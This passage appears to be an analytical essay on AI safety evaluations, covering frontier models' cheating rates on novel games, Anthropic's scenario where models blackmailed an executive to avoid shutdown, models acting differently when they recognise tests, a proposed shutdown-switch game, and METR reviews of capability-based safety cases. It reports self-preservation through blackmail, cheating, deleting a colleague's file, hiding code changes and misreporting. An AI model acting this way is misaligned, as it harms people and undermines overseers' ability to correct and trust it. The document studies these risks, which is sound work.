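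The individual rates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2, and Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The four models aren't independent cases either. Fable 5.2 is newer than Opus 5 and comes from the same company, which may simply have got better at teaching models both to solve problems and not to cheat.

The older models don't show the pattern. Sol's game score was 30 times GPT-5.4's, but the two cheated at about the same rate. Opus 4.7 had the lowest game score of the four and cheated least. With 475 independent runs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so most of the differences among these models could be due to chance.

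Training seems to explain more of the cheating than skill does. AISI found that a model's cheating depends substantially on how its developers trained it and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Gray Swan's figures fit this finding, since OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of runs, close to Astra's rate.

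These results don't support the idea that success at novel games makes a model dangerous, but they are also poor evidence that it makes a model safe. Cheating differs from seeking power, and an agent that deletes a colleague's file gains nothing it could use later. A model that never cheats on small tasks might still behave badly when more is at stake. Even a low rate of cheating produces many cases when a company runs many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July experiments. If 20,000 agents cheated at Astra's rate of 0.8%, there would be 160 cases.

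Asking models about their conduct can't replace observing it. UK AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

### Giving an agent a reason to protect itself

Cheating rates don't measure what an agent would do to avoid being shut down. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by giving 16 models from several companies control of email accounts in fictional businesses. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

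Many people objected that the scenario practically suggested blackmail. The researchers supplied a threat, a deadline and a damaging secret, and left few other options, so a model trained on stories could easily guess what was supposed to happen next. Anthropic now partly agrees. It traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

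If the models were completing a familiar story, the 96% blackmail rate is weak evidence that they valued their own survival. It is still some evidence of how they might act, because blackmail would harm a real executive just as much if the model had got the idea from fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 7% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated, so the models were not simply playing along with a test.

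That difference makes newer results harder to interpret. In October 2025 Anthropic ran these scenarios on Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed clear signs of recognising all three as tests. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company says it therefore didn't trust the results to represent real situations and chose not to report them in full. Anthropic has since announced that its newer models no longer use blackmail. Some of this is probably real improvement, but a model could also behave well because it recognises a famous test.

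In 2026 Anthropic followed this up with more varied case studies, in which models acted against a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. The company hopes that concrete cases, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, will help developers measure similar failures. The case studies show that such failures can happen, but because they were chosen for this purpose, they aren't a good guide to how often the failures occur.

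The blackmail scenario required almost none of the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests. The model didn't have to explore or work out any rules, because the emails contained all the information it needed. A model that would score close to zero on the games could still choose blackmail. The games have the opposite limitation, since they require a lot of exploration but give a player no reason to misbehave.

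A novel game could combine the two and largely avoid the objection about the prompt. Suppose a version of ls20 contained a switch that ended the agent's run and an unmarked tile that disabled the switch, and the instructions mentioned neither. An agent would have to explore to discover that it could prevent its own shutdown. Researchers could see whether it disabled the switch when doing so helped it win and when it didn't. They could also add a clear rule against disabling the switch and see whether that made a difference. Until the summer of 2026, a test like this would have revealed little, because most models would never have worked out what the tile did.

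### How long does "it can't" stay true?

Companies already argue that their models are safe because they are unable to cause a catastrophe. Causing one on purpose takes both motive and ability, so a company that can show its model lacks the ability doesn't need to determine its motives. This argument is attractive because motives are hard to measure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case on misaligned models by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means being able to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also makes claims about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether Anthropic's safeguards would catch them. The limitations it lists include that the models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

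In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

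If the argument depends mostly on limited capability, it holds only while capability stays limited. The risk report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, when Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Nine days later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The METR review came out 97 days after the report's cut-off date.

If a company measures its models every 90 days and each outside review takes another 97, people are relying on measurements that are 187 days old just before a new review arrives. The best score on the private ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 0.37% to 99.9% in 161 days, so a sound safety argument based on these games could have become worthless between two reviews.

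Other abilities may well improve more slowly. Game scores can also make progress look more sudden than it is, since a model can get better at exploring and remembering for months before it finishes many levels. Part of the rise in scores came from changes to the setup.

This last point further weakens arguments from inability. A finding that a model can't do something should no longer count once its developer changes the memory or tools around it, or once a new model appears. Testing the separate abilities, as Everitt and colleagues did in Blocksworld, might also give some warning while the overall score is still close to zero.

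An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability can lose its supporting evidence before anyone knows whether the model has gained that capability. For example, Anthropic's report of February 2026 claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk by automating research. The model had become too capable for the available tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim.

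METR examined the same kind of risk again for the models of 15 July, this time with much more access to private information. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July and four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.
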